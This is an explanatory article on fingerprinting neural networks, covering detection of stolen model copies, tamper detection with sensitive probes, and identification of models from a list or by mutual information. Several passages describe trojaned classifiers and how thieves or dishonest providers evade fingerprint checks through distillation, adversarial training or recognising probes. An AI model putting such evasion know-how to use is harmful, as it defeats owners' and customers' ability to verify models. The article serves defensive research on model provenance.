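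GanFinger took 49 seconds to generate its probes and conferrable examples took nearly 16 hours, not counting the time to train the other networks. Ren and colleagues built a library of 186 CIFAR-10 networks but used 60 of them to make and select the probes. They tested the probes on 100 copies and only 25 unrelated networks. On the threshold-averaged measure that IPGuard's designers used, GanFinger scored 0.847 and MetaFinger 0.672. GanFinger's average scores on copies stayed above 0.9 under pruning. After two rounds of adversarial training, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the network design. Those two rounds are a milder attack than the adversarial training from scratch that removed conferrable examples.

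### One change for many pictures

All these methods look for individual images whose labels carry over to a copy. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that extraction reproduces the overall shape of the decision boundary better than its position at any one point. When they sent extracted copies points that lay exactly on the known model's boundary, the copies clearly favoured one class, so their own boundaries did not pass through those points.

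To capture the overall shape, they use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern v that changes the model's label for almost any picture it is added to. The label of x + v must differ from the label of x for at least a share 1 − δ of pictures x, and the length of v must stay below a fixed limit. Their patterns changed more than 80% of labels.

The map with borders helps explain why such a pattern describes the whole boundary. Suppose we draw an arrow from each of many points along the shortest route to the nearest border. If the arrows pointed in all directions, no single step could take most of the points across. In real networks, most of the arrows lie within a small set of directions, so one well-chosen step works for most pictures. An extracted copy's set of directions resembles the original's, while separately trained networks have different sets. On small pictures of clothing,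 the only dataset used for this comparison, the mismatch with the known model was about a third as large for copies as for unrelated networks.

The owner cannot compute the suspect's own patterns without seeing its weights. Peng and colleagues therefore compute v from the known model, choose 100 varied pictures, and send the suspect each picture with and without v. If v also fits the suspect's boundary, adding it should sharply lower the suspect's confidence in its original outputs. The fingerprint is the full list of outputs for the pictures with and without v.

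To compare the fingerprints of two models, another network, the encoder, turns each fingerprint into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists of copies closer to the known model's list and those of unrelated models farther away. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, so a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The training used five copies and five unrelated models.

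The AUC was 1.0 on the clothing pictures, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. All the copies came from extraction, which makes these results much more impressive than the same scores on pruned copies would be. The universal pattern v seems to be part of the reason for the high scores, because the encoder separated the models less well when each picture had its own adversarial change instead. Enough adversarial training did hide a copy, but it lowered the copy's accuracy by 17 points.

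The method could require 4,000 queries per test, because Peng and colleagues recommend 20 fingerprints for a decision and each takes 200 queries.

### Training the probes and the verifier together

The encoder learns how to compare answers, but the probes are fixed before its training begins. *MetaV* trains both at once. Its verifier is a small network that takes a suspect's outputs on all 100 probes and returns the probability that the suspect is a copy. At each step, the method draws one copy and one unrelated model from the owner's collection. It then adjusts the probes' pixels and the verifier's weights to increase

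log p(known model) + log p(copy) + log(1 − p(unrelated model)),

where p is the verifier's output. The probes don't have to be adversarial, and a copy doesn't have to repeat any particular answer. Any difference in outputs that the verifier can learn will do, which is why the method also works for networks that predict doses or generate pictures.

*MetaV* reports that, for a skin-lesion classifier, one threshold separated every copy from every unrelated model among 70 test models. Training the probes and verifier took about 200 seconds, but the owner first needs the collection of models. Training over a hundred ImageNet models would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware.

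LiteGuard, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, aims to work with far fewer models than MetaV. MetaV can overfit to a small collection of models by learning their peculiarities. For 100 probes and CIFAR-100's 100 classes, it adjusts about 1.3 million numbers together, most of them in the verifier. LiteGuard gives each probe its own verifier, which turns a weighted sum of the model's outputs into a probability, and trains each probe and its verifier separately from the other pairs. Each pair has about 3,200 numbers, nearly all of them the probe's pixel values.

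LiteGuard also adds checkpoints to the collection, which are snapshots that developers save while a network trains. For CIFAR-100, it kept a snapshot every 20 passes through the data, from the 400th pass onward, in a training run of 600. The outputs of earlier snapshots are too random to be useful, and the last snapshots are too similar to the finished model.

In the main test, the owner had only two finished models, the known model and one unrelated model, plus their checkpoints. The test models were 91 copies and 100 unrelated networks that were not used in training. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936 and MetaV 0.676. Adding only checkpoints to MetaV raised its AUC to 0.809, and adding only separate verifiers raised it to 0.793, so the two changes contributed about equally.

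MetaV does much better with more trained models. On a task that predicts properties of molecules, it reached 0.849 with ten models of each kind, while LiteGuard reached 0.858 with two of each. With 30 of each, MetaV roughly equalled LiteGuard with five of each. LiteGuard mainly reduces the training needed, so an owner who already has a large collection of models would benefit less.

### Do the training models resemble the ones met later?

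All of these methods except the noise-grown probes learn from models the owner has collected and are then used to judge models made by others. Researchers usually assume that the collected models are representative of those others.

Conferrable examples scored almost perfectly on the models used to craft them but 0.49 on new ones, even though the new models came from the same dataset. The search had fitted the images to the 18 unrelated models it used. Chance can't explain the drop, because an image that 42% of unrelated models match would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of matching none of 18 drawn at random. Crafting the images with more models helps, and Ren and colleagues found no sign of a limit. GanFinger's score rose from 0.632 with five networks of each kind to 0.726 with ten, 0.791 with 15 and 0.847 with 20.

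Some tests hide this problem, including the one in *MetaV*, which divides its 140 skin-lesion models at random into a training half and a test half. Of the 70 copies, 48 are pruned, with two at each level of pruning. About half of the pruned copies in the test half would therefore have a counterpart in the training half pruned to the same level, and most of the others would have one pruned to a similar level. The perfect result shows that the method recognises modifications it has already seen, which is easier than recognising those a thief might make.

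In two studies, unrelated models looked more like copies when their design had not been used to train the fingerprinting method. *MetaFinger* used only ResNets in training, and its probes matched 4% of the time on unrelated ResNets but 12% on InceptionV3. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Peng and colleagues, extracted copies of every design had an average similarity of about 0.99 to the known model. Unrelated networks averaged 0.05 for ResNet, the design used to train the encoder, and 0.30 for GoogLeNet. Both differences raise the risk of falsely accusing the owner of an independently trained model, though neither would cause many false accusations at a sensible threshold.

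For copies, what matters most is how the thief made them. LiteGuard's training set contained no modified copies at all, so its results show which modifications an owner has to anticipate. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-100 from Yang and colleagues:

| Modification | LiteGuard | MetaV | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.996 | 0.776 | 0.903 |
| Pruning | 0.955 | 0.728 | 0.731 |
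| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.975 | 0.681 | 0.752 |
| Weight noise, then fine-tuning | 0.986 | 0.707 | 0.642 |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | 0.980 | 0.511 | 0.780 |
| Distillation | 0.786 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

LiteGuard recognised copies with modified weights without having seen any, so the assumption does little harm there. Distilled copies were harder to recognise. For a network that predicts a property of proteins, LiteGuard's AUC on them was 0.534, barely above chance. The universal-perturbation method also did far worse on distilled copies than its designers' results suggest. It probably suffered from having only one model of each kind to learn from, and CIFAR-100 may also have been harder because it has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

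An owner can include distilled copies among the models used to craft the probes, but still has to guess how the thief will distil. Lukas et al. crafted their CIFAR-10 probes on 18 extracted copies, all trained in the ordinary way from random weights. The extracted copies that escaped detection were instead trained adversarially or started from pretrained weights.

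## Can probe images show that a model has been altered?

A hospital checking its supplier's server needs a fragile fingerprint, a set of probes whose labels change after any modification, however small, whereas an owner looking for stolen copies wants probes whose labels survive modification.

After a model is deployed, a cloud provider may quietly compress it to save storage, or an intruder may insert a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) describes a face-recognition network that names people correctly but labels anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses "A. J. Buckley". Neither compression nor a trojan has much effect on how a model handles ordinary pictures.

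The test needs no threshold. The customer stores the known model's labels for a few probes, sends the probes to the server, and treats even one changed label as evidence of alteration. An unaltered network always gives the same picture the same label, so He and colleagues report no false alarms. In practice, the provider's hardware may round sums differently from the customer's, which could change the label of a probe almost exactly on a boundary even without tampering. An authorised update changes labels too. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) accept in *VerIDeep*, a longer version of the work, that their test can't distinguish an update from an attack, so the customer has to make new probes after every update.

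### Finding an image that responds to the weights

Let W be the network's weights, x an image and fᵢ(W, x) the output for class i. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output becomes approximately

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw,

where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, a list of how fast it responds to each one. Adversarial searches use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

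The customer doesn't know Δw in advance. He and colleagues therefore look for an image whose gradients are large, by maximising

S(x) = Σ ‖gᵢ‖²,

the sum of their squared lengths over all classes. They justify this by treating the squared change in each output as proportional to ‖gᵢ‖². That is true on average if Δw points in a random direction, but a particular modification may mostly affect weights to which the image doesn't respond.

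The search starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels to increase S, keeping the result close enough to the original to look normal to the provider. Each of these sensitive samples took about three seconds to make. He and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights, because all the attacks they knew of altered that layer and the output responds to it most strongly.

### Why the label may not change

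A large change in the outputs doesn't always change the top class. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w, equal to 1, and its images have two pixels with brightness a and b. It gives "cat" a score of w × a and "dog" a score of b. The gradient of the "cat" score with respect to w is a, so the score is more sensitive to changes in w when the first pixel is brighter.

If an image has a = 10 and b = 2, tampering that lowers w from 1 to 0.9 reduces the "cat" score from 10 to 9, and the label stays "cat". The label would change only if w fell by more than 80%. If an image has a = 2.1 and b = 2, the same tampering reduces the "cat" score from 2.1 to 1.89, and the label changes to "dog". The gradient for the second image is only about a fifth as large, but that image is the better probe if the server returns only a label. It can't detect an increase in w, which requires a probe on the other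 side of the boundary, such as one with a = 1.9 and b = 2.

A single image also misses changes to many of the weights. The network multiplies each weight by the output of the unit that feeds it, so a weight has no effect on the network's output for an image if that unit outputs 0. He and colleagues generate a pool of sensitive samples and choose images from it one at a time, always taking the one that activates the most units not activated by the earlier choices. In *VerIDeep*, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 tracked units in a face-recognition network.

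They tested the probes on a trojaned version of that network, on a traffic-sign classifier altered to misread stop signs, and on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights had been reduced from 32 to 8 bits. The server returned only the top label.

| Alteration | Missed with 1 sensitive sample | Missed with 2 | Missed with 3 | Ordinary images needed to miss only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 21 |
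| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 83 |
| Stop sign read as a 100 km/h limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 77 |
| 8-bit weights | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 126 |

Choosing images that cover different units seems to improve detection. If two probes failed independently, they would both miss the first stop-sign attack about 1.5% of the time, but the measured rate was 0.04%. But the 10,000 repetitions used for each figure varied only the choice of probes, not the tampering, so the table gives little evidence about other alterations of the same kind.

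Compression, which had lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points, was the hardest change to detect. In *VerIDeep*, detection improved greatly when the server returned its top three classes in order instead of only the top label, and one probe then always detected the compression. Returning the top label with its probability to two decimals did no better than the label alone, because most of those probabilities rounded to 100%.

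### How many probes does a check need?

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, work with labels alone and ask how many queries a check requires. If each probe has a probability p of changing label after an alteration, and the probes respond independently, then s probes detect the alteration with probability

c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

For 99% confidence, seven probes are enough when p is 50%, but the customer needs 459 when p is 1%.

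One study compared four ways of choosing probes on networks that read handwritten digits. The baseline was ordinary test pictures, and fewer than 2% of them changed label after the network was quantized, pruned of small weights, fine-tuned or watermarked. One alternative adds a little random noise to every weight and keeps the test pictures whose labels change. Another makes adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, using the smallest step that still produces enough of them. In IPGuard's tests, images made with this method often landed too far past the decision boundary. The small-step images did best on average, and up to 86% of them changed label.

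The remaining method sets every pixel to black or white at random, without using the model. Training fixes the labels of realistic digits but not the decision boundaries elsewhere, so Le Merrer and Trédan expected the labels of random images to be sensitive to changes in the model. On a network with a published trojan, 46% of the random images changed label, compared with 5% of the test pictures. By their formula, ten random images would detect the trojan 99.8% of the time and ten test pictures about 42% of the time. But random pixels would look odd to anyone who inspected the queries.

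Probe images don't detect every alteration. When Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights smaller than 0.003 to zero in one network, none of the 10,000 test pictures changed label. With a cut-off of 0.004, accuracy changed by 0.02 points, but their 100 probes still didn't detect the alteration. So unchanged labels can't prove that the weights are intact, although a changed label is strong evidence of alteration.

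### Steep boundaries

In the two-pixel example, the first image had a large gradient but lay far from the boundary, and the second lay near the boundary but had a small gradient. An image with a = 20.1 and b = 20 has both advantages. "Cat" leads by only 0.1, as in the second image, but the "cat" score changes almost ten times as fast with w. A 0.5% fall in w is therefore enough to change the label, compared with 4.8% for the second image. In general, the change needed is roughly the lead divided by the rate at which the lead changes with the weights.

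Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, short for steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting, search for images of this kind. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, write the loss that the search minimises as

var(y) − λ‖y‖,

where y holds the logits of the K highest-scoring classes and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The variance is 0 when all K classes tie, which puts the image where their regions meet. The second term rewards large logits. With K = 3 and λ = 0.1, logits of 9, 5 and 1 give a loss of about 9.6, three logits of 5 give −0.9, and three logits of 10 give −1.7. The search therefore prefers a tie at high scores.

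High scores matter because a logit is a sum of weights multiplied by unit outputs. Larger logits usually come from larger unit outputs, which are also the gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. The loss therefore serves as a proxy for S. This saves time, because raising S directly by gradient ascent requires second derivatives.

A larger K also helps because a random shift is more likely to change which class is ahead. With two tied classes, the original one stays ahead about half the time. With ten, it would stay ahead only one time in ten if their scores shifted independently and by similar amounts. The earlier *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) already placed probes where several classes meet. SDBF adds the steepness and also spreads its probes over different parts of the boundary.

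SDBF's designers report these detection rates on ImageNet for a single probe and a single returned label:

| Alteration | Sensitive sample | SDBF, K = 2 | SDBF, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of the last layer | 35.4% | 62.1% | 91.4% |
| Backdoor (a trojan) | 67.1% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Pruning | 72.2% | 89.4% | 95.4% |

Hoque and colleagues got much lower figures in an independent test. They made 270 altered models, covering three designs and three datasets, and counted how often a single probe changed label. The rate was 49.4% for SDBF, 13.0% for sensitive samples and 7.1% for ordinary images. The two studies used different models and alterations, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, and SDBF did much better than sensitive samples in both. By the formula from *TamperNN*, these averages mean that 99% confidence of detecting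 an alteration requires 7 SDBF probes, 34 sensitive samples or 63 ordinary images. Real checks may need more, because the averages include alterations that hardly any probe detects.

All these rates assume a provider who doesn't try to hide the change. Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can often recognise sensitive probes and keep them from detecting the tampering, which usually removes the probes' advantage over ordinary images.

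### The ImageNet comparison

In 2022, Maho and colleagues used the published code to run sensitive samples on their 35 ImageNet classifiers. They made 20 samples for each classifier, more than the eight they say are recommended, and tried distortion limits of 8/255 and 16/255 of the pixel range. They then tested whether two selected ordinary images could detect alterations instead. The table gives the share of variants that each test failed to distinguish from the original.

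| Variant | 20 sensitive samples, limit 8/255 | 20 sensitive samples, limit 16/255 | 2 ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 18.1% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 20.3% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Pruning, all layers | 15.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Pruning, last layer | 31.5% | 21.4% | 16.9% |
| Pruning, whole filters | 57.4% | 48.5% | 0% |
| Half precision (16-bit weights) | 100% | 97.1% | 0% |
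| JPEG compression of the input | 100% | 97.1% | 0% |
| Fewer colour levels in the input | 77.0% | 63.4% | 0% |
| Stronger contrast in the input | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomized smoothing (a vote over noisy copies of the input) | 35.7% | 31.0% | 0% |

At the smaller limit, the sensitive samples did not distinguish any half-precision or JPEG variant from its original. The JPEG result is less worrying because compressing the input leaves the weights unchanged, and the search selects only for sensitivity to weights. Half precision does alter the weights, but rounding typically changes each one by less than one part in 2,000. Such a small change alters a probe's label only if the probe lies extremely close to a boundary or responds very steeply, and the search for sensitive samples does not require a probe to be near a boundary or its label to change. The failure on filter pruning is more worrying,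 since those variants had lost between 10% and 30% of their filters.

The two ordinary images did so well because Maho and colleagues assumed that the tester knew every model the server might be running. The tester could run the original and all its variants beforehand on 20,000 images and pick images whose labels ruled the variants out. This failed only for some variants of five of the 35 classifiers. Pruning had removed at least 70% of the weights in these variants' last layer but, according to Maho and colleagues, hardly changed the outputs.

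Sensitive samples were chosen without such a list, so the comparison gave the ordinary images a large advantage. Maho and colleagues didn't test sensitive samples that were also selected using the known variants' answers. The perfect score on most rows also doesn't extend to modifications outside the list. A provider could compress inputs at a JPEG quality that the tester never tried, or fine-tune on different pictures, and the resulting model might give both images the original labels. Two well-chosen photographs may be enough for a hospital that wants to rule out a few specific shortcuts, such as half precision. If it wants to detect any alteration, it needs probes that don't depend on guessing the alteration, and SDBF's are the more promising of those tested here.

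## How few ordinary images can pick out a model from a known list?

A tester could use two ordinary photographs to distinguish a classifier from nearly all of its variants because the tester had already run every candidate on 20,000 images. The same preparation lets a tester pick one model out of a list of more than a thousand. This is the first of FBI's two procedures, and it assumes that the suspect is on the tester's list, which Maho and colleagues call the "walled garden" assumption. For example, a company might want to know which of its own releases a device is running.

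### Narrowing the list

The tester first runs every listed model on every image and stores the answers. This requires no gradients and no contact with the suspect model. The tester then sends the suspect the image that should narrow the list most, removes every model whose stored answer differs from the suspect's, and chooses the next image based only on the remaining models.

Suppose the list has five models from three families, and the tester has two images:

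| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Image 2 | cat | cat | dog | dog | fox |

For detection, a good image is one that would leave few outsiders (listed models from other families) if the suspect did belong to the named family. The score of an image x is therefore the expected number of outsiders left:

s(x) = Σ O(y) × F(y) / F.

The sum runs over every answer y that some family member gives to x. O(y) counts the remaining outsiders that answer y, F(y) counts the remaining family members that do, and F is the number of family members still on the list. The tester sends the image with the lowest score.

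In a test for family A, image 1 scores 1 because both members and one outsider, B1, answer "cat". Image 2 scores 0 because no outsider answers "cat". The tester therefore sends image 2. The suspect belongs to A if it answers "cat" and to another family if it answers "dog" or "fox".

The weights F(y)/F matter when members of a family give different outputs for the same image. In a test for family B, image 1 would leave A1 and A2 if the suspect were B1, and only C1 if it were B2. The two cases are equally likely, so the score is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5.

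Detection stops when one of three things happens:

- No outsider remains. The suspect belongs to the family.
- No family member remains. The suspect does not belong to it.
- All the remaining models, inside and outside the family, agree with one another on every image. The test has failed, because no further query can separate them.

If we could send only image 1 and the suspect model labeled it "cat", a test for family A would fail because the suspect could still be A1, A2 or B1.

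Identification continues until a single family remains, and the score becomes the expected number of families left:

s(x) = Σ G(y) × M(y) / M.

G(y) is the number of families with at least one remaining member that outputs y, M(y) is the number of remaining models that output y, and M is the total number of remaining models. On image 1, the output "cat" leaves families A and B, and "dog" leaves B and C, so the score is 2 × 3/5 + 2 × 2/5 = 2. On image 2, every output leaves exactly one family, so the score is 1 and a single query identifies the family.

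Choosing the best image at each step does not always give the shortest test. Suppose six outsiders, numbered 1 to 6, remain. One image would eliminate outsiders 1, 2, 4 and 5, another would eliminate 1, 2 and 3, and a third would eliminate 4, 5 and 6. The tester starts with the first image because it eliminates the most, and then needs both of the others to eliminate 3 and 6. The second and third images alone would have eliminated all six. Checking combinations of images would take more computation, since a collection of 20,000 images contains about 200 million pairs, and the step-by-step tests turned out to be short anyway.

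### The models and images

Maho and colleagues took their 35 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries. By their count, six are separately trained versions of one design, EfficientNet-b0. Each version counts as an original with its own family, so the tester has to distinguish models that differ only in their training.

They then applied 33 modifications to each original:

| Modification | Settings |
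|---|---|
| Half precision | 16-bit weights |
| JPEG compression of the input | seven quality levels, from 30 to 90 |
| Stronger contrast in the input | one setting |
| Fewer colour levels in the input | 3 to 7 bits per colour channel |
| Randomized smoothing | a vote over 100 noisy copies, at six noise levels |
| Fine-tuning | all layers, or the last layer only |
| Pruning, all layers | 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% of weights |
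| Pruning, whole filters | 10%, 20% or 30% of filters |
| Pruning, last layer | 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of weights |

They discarded every variant that had lost more than 15% of its original's accuracy. That left 1,081 models, including the originals, with 25 to 33 variants in each family. Some of the modifications are mild. Pruning across all layers removes at most 4% of the weights, whereas Lukas et al. pruned up to 80% when they tested conferrable examples. A few originals, though, lost too much accuracy when even 2% of their weights were pruned. The collection contains no models made by extraction.

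The probes came from 20,000 ImageNet test images that were not used to train or modify the models. The images have no labels, but the tester doesn't need them because the test only compares one model's answer with another's. There are about 21.6 million stored answers for each kind of output.

### One to five queries

For detection, Maho and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 cases in which the tester's guess was right and 1,000 in which it was wrong. Whenever the test was conclusive, it took at most three queries, and usually one. Wrong guesses took about as many queries as right ones, even though the score is designed only to confirm a correct guess.

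One query is enough only if the tester chooses the image well. When the suspect returned a single label, on average 0.28% of the images, or about 56 of the 20,000, could settle a test for a whole family in one query. A tester with a few hundred photographs might therefore have only one that works. The share was 0.31% for narrower families, such as the pruned versions of one original, and 0.37% for a single exact model. Large families are harder to detect because their members give more varied answers, so a model outside the family is more likely to match one of them.

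Identification took about twice as many queries as detection, but never more than five. Testing the 35 families one at a time, with one query per test, would take 18 queries on average, because the tester would rule out half of the other 34 families before reaching the right one.

The number of queries grew slowly with the length of the list. Maho and colleagues fitted an approximate law for the average:

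queries ≈ 0.002 × (average family size × number of families) / k + β(k),

where k is the number of classes in each answer and β(k) is a constant for each k. The product in brackets is simply the number of models on the list. For a suspect that returns one label, 500 more models therefore add about one query, and for a suspect that returns five classes, it takes 2,500 more. The law describes lists of up to about a thousand models and may overstate the cost for much longer ones. If each query cut the list by the same factor, the number of queries would grow only with the logarithm of its length.

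### Why a longer answer helps

One query identified 90% of the families when the suspect model returned its five most probable classes in order, but one was rarely enough when the model returned only a single label.

A single image could separate 35 families only if each family gave it a different label. At most one of those labels can be correct, so at least 34 families would have to be wrong. Maho and colleagues argue that such images must be rare or absent because all the original models are more than 70% accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't quite show this, because models that are wrong on 20% of images could all be wrong on the same 20%, each with its own label. In practice, models often make the same mistake, as Lukas et al. found with CIFAR-10 networks, which leaves even fewer images on which all the labels differ.

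Answers that list several classes avoid the problem because training rewards a network only for putting the correct class first. Two accurate models will both rank "tabby cat" first for a picture of a tabby, but nothing in their training makes them rank the same classes second or fifth. If ten classes are plausible for a picture, there are ten possible single labels but 30,240 possible ordered lists of five. A tester who can see five classes can also use a much smaller collection of images, because many more of the images can each settle a test alone.

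The extra detail also separates variants of the same original model. The tester can still recognise the family here because they have stored each variant's own answers.

### Models that no image could separate

A test fails when a model inside the family and one outside it give the same answer to all 20,000 images. This happened only for the narrower families and for single models. Every such pair was two variants of the same original model, so the tester could always identify the original but occasionally couldn't tell how it had been modified.

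All the failures occurred when the tester's guess was right, because the suspect is then more likely to be a model that is hard to tell apart. Suppose a family has four members, and one of them is indistinguishable from one of the 1,077 outsiders. The suspect is that member one time in four when the guess is right, but it is that outsider only one time in 1,077 when the guess is wrong, which is less than once in 1,000 trials on average.

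### When the suspect is not on the list

The tests can be this short only because the list is complete. A positive result means that the tester has eliminated every other model on the list, and it does not measure resemblance. If image 2 in the example is a photograph of a cat, nearly any competent classifier will answer "cat", so the test would place an unrelated rival's model from outside the list in family A after a single query.

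A variant missing from the list causes the opposite error. Suppose a thief fine-tunes A1, and the new version labels image 2 "dog". Detection would wrongly find that it wasn't stolen, and identification would attribute it to family B. If it labeled the image "bird" instead, no model on the list would remain, and the first two stopping rules would contradict each other, which would at least reveal the gap. No list can cover every variant, because settings such as the noise level in randomized smoothing can take any value.

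The test also cannot recover from a single changed answer, because it never restores an eliminated model. Images that divide a list well are probably often close to some model's decision boundary. Kiseleva's quantized classifier changed 24.5% of its answers on images near the boundary. If an unlisted copy changed each answer independently at that rate, it would match its original on three such images only 43% of the time. Even a listed variant can change its answer between queries if it uses randomized smoothing, because fresh noise can alter the result of a close vote.

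Exact agreement can also serve as a test without a list. Godinot and colleagues propose sending an ordinary image that the known model misclassifies and flagging the suspect if it gives the same wrong label. An exact copy always does. An unrelated model escapes with probability d, its rate of disagreement with the known model on such images, and they prove that

d ≥ (D − e′) / e,

where D is the two models' disagreement rate on all images, e is the known model's error rate and e′ is the suspect's. The reasoning is short. If the two models disagree on an image that the known model gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so such images make up at most e′ of the total. The remaining disagreement, at least D − e′, falls on images that the known model gets wrong.

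The bound gives no guarantee for the ImageNet networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained, because each network's error rate was higher than the rate at which two of them disagreed. But two networks disagreed on 44.8% of misclassified images, so a query with one such image would clear an unrelated network about 45% of the time. If answers to different images were independent, an unrelated network would match on ten such images about 0.3% of the time. A modified copy might also miss at least one of the ten, so requiring more matches would let more stolen models go undetected.

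Incomplete lists cause the same problem when testing language models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which studies the models inside coding agents, notes that an identifier limited to a fixed list assigns every query to a listed model, even when the true one is missing. The paper therefore adds a separate detector that accepts or rejects the best match.

Requiring exact agreement works even less well for language models, because they often choose their words partly at random. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each model gave each answer. A new answer then raises or lowers each model's score according to those counts. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count, so an answer that a model has never given lowers its score sharply without ruling it out, and later answers can raise the score again. For instance,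 if a model gave the same answer all eight times and the list of possible answers has 20 entries, that answer gets a probability of 8.1/10, or 81%, and every other answer gets 0.1/10, or 1%.

Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time. On the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, this scoring was right 92% of the time with forty answers, compared with 76% for counting matches with each model's most common answer. Choosing the questions step by step helped here too. Ten questions chosen this way, each asked twice, identified 81.1% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when Parikh chose again using a different half of the answers, only four of the ten questions stayed the same, and the advantage is likely to be smaller for models outside the list.

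## How does mutual information reveal a link to an unknown variant?

No list can include every variant of a model, so FBI has a second procedure for suspects that the tester has never seen. The tester sends a batch of ordinary images and measures how closely the suspect's successes and mistakes follow the known model's. The suspect doesn't have to repeat any stored answer exactly, so a single changed answer weakens the overall pattern only a little and can't clear a stolen copy. The tester picks the whole batch at the start, so no query depends on an earlier answer.

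### Treating a modification as noise

Maho and colleagues borrow the noisy channel from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message arrives with some symbols changed. In FBI, the known model's answers are the original message, the thief's modification is the noise, and the suspect's answers are the received message. A table of probabilities describes the noise. Its entry W(z | y) is the probability that the variant answers z when the original answers y. If the modification is mild, W(y | y) is close to 1 for every answer y.

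The method relies on the assumption that a variant's answers depend statistically on its original's answers, while an unrelated model's answers do not. The assumption about unrelated models can only be roughly true, because some images are easy for every classifier. How close it is to true depends on which images the tester sends.

The table is far too large to estimate from a few hundred queries. With 1,000 classes, it has a million entries when the suspect returns one label and about a billion billion when it returns three. Maho and colleagues therefore reduce every answer to a single number, the rank of a reference class. The reference class is the picture's true class if the tester knows it, and otherwise the class that most of the tester's models put first. If the reference class is "tabby cat" and the suspect returns "fox", "tabby cat" and "lynx", in that order, the answer becomes 2.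 If "tabby cat" is missing from the list, the answer becomes 0.

A top-k output then has only k + 1 possible values, and the table has (k + 1)² entries. That is 4 entries for a single label, 16 for three classes and 36 for five. With a single label, the answer is simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. (The 20,000 images in their experiments had no labels, so "right" there meant agreeing with the majority of the models.)

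The reduction discards which wrong class a model predicted. If the known model labels a cat as a dog and the suspect labels it as a fox, FBI treats the two answers as the same because both are wrong. The wrong label can be good evidence, and Godinot and colleagues propose a simple test that uses only wrong labels.

### From a likelihood ratio to mutual information

Suppose for a moment that the tester knows exactly how the thief modified the model, and therefore knows W. There are two hypotheses. If the suspect is a variant, it answers z with probability W(z | y) when the known model answers y. If it is unrelated, it answers z with some overall probability P(z), whatever the known model answered. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best test between two such hypotheses. For each image, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities,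 and then adds up the results:

s = Σ log [W(z | y) / P(z)].

No other test catches more copies at the same false positive rate.

As an example, take 100 images and a suspect that returns one label. Both models are wrong on 65 images and both are right on 25. The known model alone is right on 5, and the suspect alone is right on another 5. Each model is therefore right on 30 images. If W matches these counts exactly, the scores are as follows, with logarithms in base 2:

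| Known model | Suspect | Images | Probability of the suspect's answer if it is a variant | If it is unrelated | Score per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25 | 25/30 = 83% | 30% | +1.47 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 65 | 65/70 = 93% | 70% | +0.41 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 5/30 = 17% | 70% | −2.07 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 5/70 = 7% | 30% | −2.07 |

A shared success counts for more than a shared mistake because successes are rarer in this batch. The total is 42.6, or 0.426 per image.

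In reality the tester doesn't know W, because the thief hasn't disclosed the modification. Maho and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from the same answers that they are testing, just as the example did. The average score per image then becomes the empirical mutual information,

I = Σ p(y, z) log₂ [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))],

where p(y, z) is the share of images on which the known model answers y and the suspect answers z, and p(y) and p(z) are the shares for each model separately. The sum runs over all pairs of answers. The result measures, in bits, how much one model's answer reduces uncertainty about the other's.

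After this substitution, the lemma no longer guarantees that the test is optimal, because it requires probabilities that the tester knows beforehand. Maho and colleagues point out that receivers in digital communication use the same score when they don't know the channel, and that the score is optimal there. That result applies to very long messages, so it is encouraging but not decisive for a test with 100 images.

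### Turning shared information into a distance

The raw score is hard to interpret because the same number of bits can indicate a strong or a weak link. *MIC* (2008) gives the example of two objects that share a thousand bits, which is a strong link if each object contains a thousand bits but a negligible one if each contains a billion. FBI therefore divides the score by a measure of how much information there was to share.

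That measure is the entropy, the average uncertainty of an answer:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

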